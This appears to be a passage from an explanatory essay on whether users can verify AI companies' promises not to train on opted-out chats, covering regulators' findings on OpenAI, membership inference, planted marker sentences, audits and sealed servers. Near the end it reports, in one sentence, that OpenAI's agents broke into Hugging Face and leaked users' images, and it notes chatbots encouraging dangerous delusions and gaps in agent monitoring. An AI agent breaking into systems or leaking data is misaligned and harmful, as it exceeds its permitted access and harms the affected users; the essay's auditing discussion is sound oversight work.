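OpenAI's 30-day limit for deleted chats doesn't apply to its training copies. The company told the regulators that it stores these de-identified copies for up to three years. If OpenAI picked the tenant's letter about mould for training in March and the tenant opted out in May, OpenAI could keep the copy for nearly three years after the opt-out.

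OpenAI had no fixed limit on how long it kept raw text from the web. It said it needed old data to repeat training runs, to investigate how data affected a model and to improve its filters. It has since adopted a formal policy of moving datasets it no longer needs into an archive that only a small group of employees can open. The federal regulator accepted this on condition that OpenAI never uses the archive to develop models and regularly reviews whether to keep each dataset. Quebec's regulator didn't, because OpenAI hadn't told users about these purposes when it collected their information.

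The regulators also recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on information it had collected without consent, or show why it couldn't. OpenAI answered that this isn't currently feasible, partly because it has no index of which data changed which weights. If OpenAI is right, an opt-out has to work before training starts, because the company can't remove the data from the finished model.

OpenAI agreed to publish and promote a Canadian blog post explaining that it may review chats and train on them. It also promised to make data exports easier to read and to show signed-out users its notice before their first chat. These changes are useful, but none would let anyone check whether the opt-out works.

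Canadians have a legal right to see the personal information a company holds about them, but OpenAI searches its training data only for details it can tie to one person, such as an email address or phone number. For a common name, it will say only whether the name appears. De-identification should remove all of these from the tenant's chat, and the better it works, the less the tenant can learn from such a request about whether OpenAI kept its promise.

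### Why a model's behaviour rarely proves anything

People who can't inspect the training data can still test the finished model with membership inference, a way to guess whether it learned from a particular text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a model's responses to examples it had seen from its responses to new ones. They showed that this could work against models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including models trained on hospital records.

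Suppose the tenant opted out before writing to the landlord and finds that the next version of ChatGPT predicts the wording of the letter very well. OpenAI may have trained on the letter, or only on thousands of others like it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often mistake an unseen example for a training example when the two are similar. They describe an auditor who brings such a test to court, where the accused company discredits it by showing the judge how often it makes this mistake.

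Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that better tests alone would not solve the problem. To convince a judge, the tenant would have to show how often the test would wrongly indicate that OpenAI had used the letter, which requires knowing how a model trained without the letter would respond to it. Nobody outside OpenAI can train that model, and OpenAI would find it very expensive.

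Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing model. One is to test the existing model on texts written after its training ended, which can't have been in its training data. But newer texts mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of training reduces this problem but limits the test to a narrow period. The company may also have collected its data months earlier, in which case neither set of texts was included.

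A third approach compares a published text with versions that the author never published. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still score the Harry Potter version as more familiar, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about it. Similarly, if the landlord had pasted the tenant's letter into another chatbot account with training on, the letter could have reached the model without OpenAI ignoring the tenant's opt-out.

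Recovering a long passage word for word is much stronger evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. But the extraction experiments suggest that this would rarely work for a letter that appeared once in the training data.

### Marker phrases

Zhang and colleagues do accept a test in which someone plants a canary, a randomly chosen piece of text, before training begins. Because the text is chosen at random, the test doesn't require training a comparison model without it, which nobody can do.

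Lists of 100 adjectives, 100 animals and 100 objects would make a million sentences of the form "the nervous heron stole the trombone". The tenant could have a computer pick one at random, type it into an opted-out chat and never use it anywhere else. When the next model comes out, the tenant could use software to measure the probability the model assigns to each of the million sentences, and rank them.

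If OpenAI didn't train on the chat, the model will still prefer some sentences to others, perhaps because it has read more about dogs than herons. But its preferences can't depend on which sentence the tenant drew. For a cutoff at rank *k* among *N* possible sentences,

chance of a false accusation ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

The chance that the tenant's sentence lands in the top 1,000 by luck is therefore at most 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1%, so luck is a poor explanation if it does land there.

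If 10,000 opted-out users each ran this test on a company that had done nothing wrong, about ten would get a result in the top 1,000 by chance. Testers would do better to agree on a rule in advance and pool their results. For example, they could test 20 sentences and count how many rank in the top 1%. Three or more would rank that high by chance only about once in 1,000 attempts, so three would be strong evidence even though none of them is convincing alone.

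A chat is in one way a better place for a marker sentence than a web page, because nobody else is likely to read it and repeat it. Rating an answer in the same chat would spoil the test by triggering the feedback exception. A meaningless string of digits would be a poor marker, because OpenAI's masking tool might remove it as a possible account number or password.

The test also requires access to the model's probabilities. Ordinary chatbot apps don't show these, though some services for software developers do.

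A marker can expose a company that trains on opted-out chats, but failing to find the marker is very weak evidence that the company doesn't. The company might have skipped that chat when it sampled its data, or trained on it without the model retaining the sentence. When Wei and colleagues planted text in training data, most of the effects they measured needed several copies, and often many.

### Markers for training by reward

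Markers work even worse when a company uses chats in reinforcement learning, which gives the model no text to copy. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a study done at Google, considers a provider that promises not to train on users' documents but may secretly do so. Markers made of random text did barely better than guessing at detecting whether the provider had broken its promise.

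Their alternative is to upload documents containing a rare mark, ask questions about them, and reward answers that include an unusual feature, such as a specific row of emojis. If the provider trains with the documents, the next model should be slightly more likely to produce that row when the mark appears. The tester then measures the change over many new documents.

The researchers trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. On questions about documents, the test identified 67% of the models trained in violation of the promise, with a margin of error from about 33% to 77%, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On meeting summaries, it identified 60% of the models trained in violation.

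Those rates wouldn't support an accusation on their own. If 100 companies took the test and ten were cheating, it would catch about seven cheats and wrongly flag nine honest companies. The test also needs the tester's examples to make up about 1% of the training data, and the effect disappears below 0.1%. A 1% share is plausible, since this stage of training can use as few as tens of thousands of examples, and 1% of 144,000 is 1,440. But a chatbot company picks its examples from a vast number of chats, and a tester can't control which ones it picks.

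The method is also harder to use on a consumer opt-out than it was in the experiment, because the tester plants the habit by giving feedback, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exclude feedback from the opt-out. It is better suited to checking promises to business customers, if their contracts don't treat feedback the same way.

### What a cooperative company could show

Most of these difficulties disappear if a company lets an inspector search its training files. The inspector could open 2,000 ordinary accounts, turn training off in half of them, and type a different marker sentence into each. Months later, the inspector would search the files for those sentences, without testing the model.

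The test needs the accounts with training on because they show whether markers get through at all. If the company picks one eligible chat in 100, about ten of the 1,000 markers from those accounts should turn up. If the switch did nothing, about ten from the opted-out accounts should also turn up, and the chance of finding none from them would be about one in 23,000. But if the company picks only one chat in 1,000, that chance would be 37% even if the switch did nothing, so the inspector would need many more accounts. The Canadian regulators already had test accounts and could have tried something like this if OpenAI had given them access.

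Companies can also use markers to measure how much their models retain. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends planting them in the training run that produces the released model, so that the result applies to the model people use. This avoids training a second model but makes the test less sensitive. The paper's markers are realistic invented texts, which an engineer can interpret more easily than random characters. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) improves the markers but still concludes that tests on one trained model detect less than tests that compare many.

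### Published summaries and outside audits

The EU's training-data summaries are easier to get than an inspection, but they don't show whether a company's opt-out software works. A company with broken software could, in good faith, give the same answer Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 5, which mentioned only people who had allowed training or sent feedback. The summaries are useful mainly when a company claims not to train on chats at all, because a false "No" would be a specific, public misstatement that a regulator could pursue.

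An auditor could test the software directly by tracing randomly chosen opted-out chats. If none of 3,000 had entered the pool eligible for training, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 got through. Out of a billion opted-out chats, that could still be almost a million. The auditor would have to trace the chats before the company separated them from users' accounts, since afterwards nobody could tell which ones had come from opted-out users.

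An audit's scope matters as much as its result. Apple pays an independent auditor to examine Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and publishes a new report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. The auditor checks whether Apple's controls over setting up and protecting the servers worked. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services, but a customer who saw only the word "audited" could easily assume the audit covered them.

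### Servers that can't keep the data

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system meant to keep personal data from everyone except the user, including Apple's own staff. Apple is trying to make a promise not to train on users' requests unnecessary, since a company can't train on requests it can't read or store.

An iPhone sends a request only after the server proves cryptographically that it is running software Apple has published. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's promise to release every version it puts into service, so that security researchers can check whether the software could save or copy users' data. If Apple secretly added a way to do this, iPhones should not send data to the altered server.

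Users still have to trust that Apple designed its chips properly and that researchers do examine the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early outside review based only on Apple's announcement, called the design a bold step forward with some flaws. Even so, users have to trust much less than with an ordinary training switch, where outsiders can't see the software at all.

With this protection, the company can't learn from users who would gladly let it, and it can't review old conversations to investigate misuse. A chatbot that remembers last month's conversation must also store it somewhere, perhaps encrypted on the user's device.

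Christakis calls most chatbot privacy protections "promise-based" because users must take them on trust and companies can change them. Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode for sensitive subjects would back its promises with technical limits, such as an unalterable log of every staff access. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a patient's history.

Christakis leaves open who would check this. A company could declare that it complies, it could follow a technical standard and have its compliance certified, or a data protection authority could award a formal seal. A declaration would leave users relying on the company's word, as they are now. Certification would help if the certifier could inspect the software and logs, and examined the training files as well as the sealed conversations.

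### Whether doubt about opt-outs should spread

The difficulty of checking an opt-out may matter beyond privacy, because the same companies make promises about the safety of their AI. The argument that doubt about their opt-outs should extend to their safety promises has three premises.

1. People who opt out rely on a promise that they can't check.
2. Many commitments about AI safety are promises of the same kind, often from the same companies.
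3. If being unable to check one promise is a reason to doubt it, it is an equal reason to doubt the others.

People who doubt opt-outs should therefore also have less faith in checks on how AI is built and used, whether by companies, auditors, regulators or courts, when those checks depend on companies' own accounts of what they do.

An ordinary user has no practical way to confirm that a company is obeying an opt-out, though marker phrases could expose some breaches.

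The Canadian findings contain good evidence for the second. The regulators relied on OpenAI's own tests for how often its models disclosed private information, just as they relied on its word about chats. They also quoted an OpenAI co-founder who said the company had confirmed before launch, in "limited evaluations", that ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models. OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face and leaked users' images also came largely from its review of its own logs.

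Some safety claims are much easier to check. Anyone can ask a released chatbot for dangerous instructions and see whether it refuses. Doubt should therefore extend mainly to claims about what happens inside a company, such as how it tests models before release or whether it monitors its agents, and much less to those about how a public model behaves.

The third premise is the weakest, because a promise that nobody can check may still be kept. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is careful. Careful companies break their opt-out promise 5% of the time, and careless ones break it 50% of the time. Careful companies keep a safety promise 95% of the time, and careless ones keep it 50% of the time. That person should think there is an 86% chance that the company will keep its safety promise. Finding out that nobody can check the opt-out should not change this estimate, since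 that is true of both kinds of company. If the person learns that the company broke its opt-out promise, the chance that it is careful falls to 29%, and the chance that it will keep the safety promise falls to 63%.

So a proven breach of an opt-out should reduce trust in safety commitments a good deal. Lack of proof alone is a reason not to have been very confident in opt-outs or safety commitments in the first place. None of the investigations, lawsuits and leaks described so far has shown a major chatbot company training on opted-out chats outside its stated exceptions.

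A company that refuses inspection falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI may have refused out of ordinary concern about trade secrets and security, and the regulators didn't treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. But a company with something to hide would also refuse, so the refusal should lower confidence a little.

### Penalties, contracts and insiders

The law gives companies a reason to keep promises that users can't check, as the Everalbum, Alexa and Google tracking cases show. Courts can also force companies to produce evidence. A judge made OpenAI give news publishers 20 million conversations, while four regulators couldn't get it to open its systems. But legal penalties deter companies only if someone suspects a breach, and outsiders can rarely see one in a chatbot.

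Business customers offer another kind of protection. They have lawyers, can take their money elsewhere, and would be alarmed if a company were caught ignoring consumers' opt-outs. Their contracts make a breach more expensive but don't make it easier to detect. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify whether AI companies keep their promises to businesses either.

Employees can see whether a company trains on opted-out chats, but customers can't. A company that did so deliberately would need the engineers who prepare the data to help or at least keep quiet, and a single whistleblower could end it. People familiar with OpenAI's practices have already talked to Reuters about the limits of its de-identification. The risk of a leak is probably the best reason to doubt that a large company would cheat on purpose.

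These replies apply less well to mistakes. An engineer who doesn't know that the software is misreading a setting can't report it, and a company can't be deterred from an error it hasn't noticed. Anyone could have seen that the switch was missing from ChatGPT's mobile site, yet OpenAI didn't finish fixing that error until November 2025. Errors in the hidden part of the system could last longer. Safety monitoring has the same problem, since a company could sincerely believe that it was monitoring all its agents when it wasn't.

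### Whether people's trust does carry over

There is little evidence on whether a broken privacy promise makes people doubt safety testing or regulators, whether or not it should. Christakis cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of nearly 4,000 American consumers, who named data privacy and security as the main condition for trusting generative AI. This suggests that privacy affects trust in the product, but it doesn't show that a broken promise would affect trust in anything else. People also often name conditions in surveys that they ignore in practice. In the same survey, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss their medical concerns with a chatbot.

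The effect may be weak for training in particular, since Malki and colleagues' participants worried about it least. News that a company had ignored the setting might shock people who had used it but matter little to most others.

Researchers could measure this by telling one group that a company had trained on opted-out chats and another that the same company had suffered a long outage, then asking both groups how much they trusted the company's safety tests and the regulators who rely on them. Any bad news may lower people's opinion of a company, so the researchers would need the outage group to separate distrust caused by a broken promise from simple annoyance.

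### What opt-outs hide from researchers

Opting out can also make AI companies slightly harder to oversee. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it uses people's chats for research "unless a user has opted out". Studies of how people use ChatGPT, or of how often it harms them, may therefore leave out users who opted out.

Leaving opted-out users out of a study matters little if they resemble everyone else. Suppose 7% of a million users have opted out, and one in 1,000 of the others has had a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged a dangerous delusion. If the rate among opted-out users is three in 1,000, perhaps because people in distress are more private, the true total is 930 + 210 = 1,140. Researchers who scaled up from the users they could study would estimate 1,000, about 12% too low.

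The gap could be far larger for deliberate misuse. If 1,000 of the million users were running scams and 800 of them had opted out, researchers would find only 200. Abuse monitoring still covers those 800, so the company could know about them while its published research made scams look rare.

Companies could correct much of this without giving researchers anyone's chats. They could publish counts from abuse monitoring that include opted-out users, and state in each study how many people it left out. They could also let users opt out of training and research separately. At the moment a single switch controls both, but someone who doesn't want to help build the next model might be willing to let researchers study whether the current one is hurting people.
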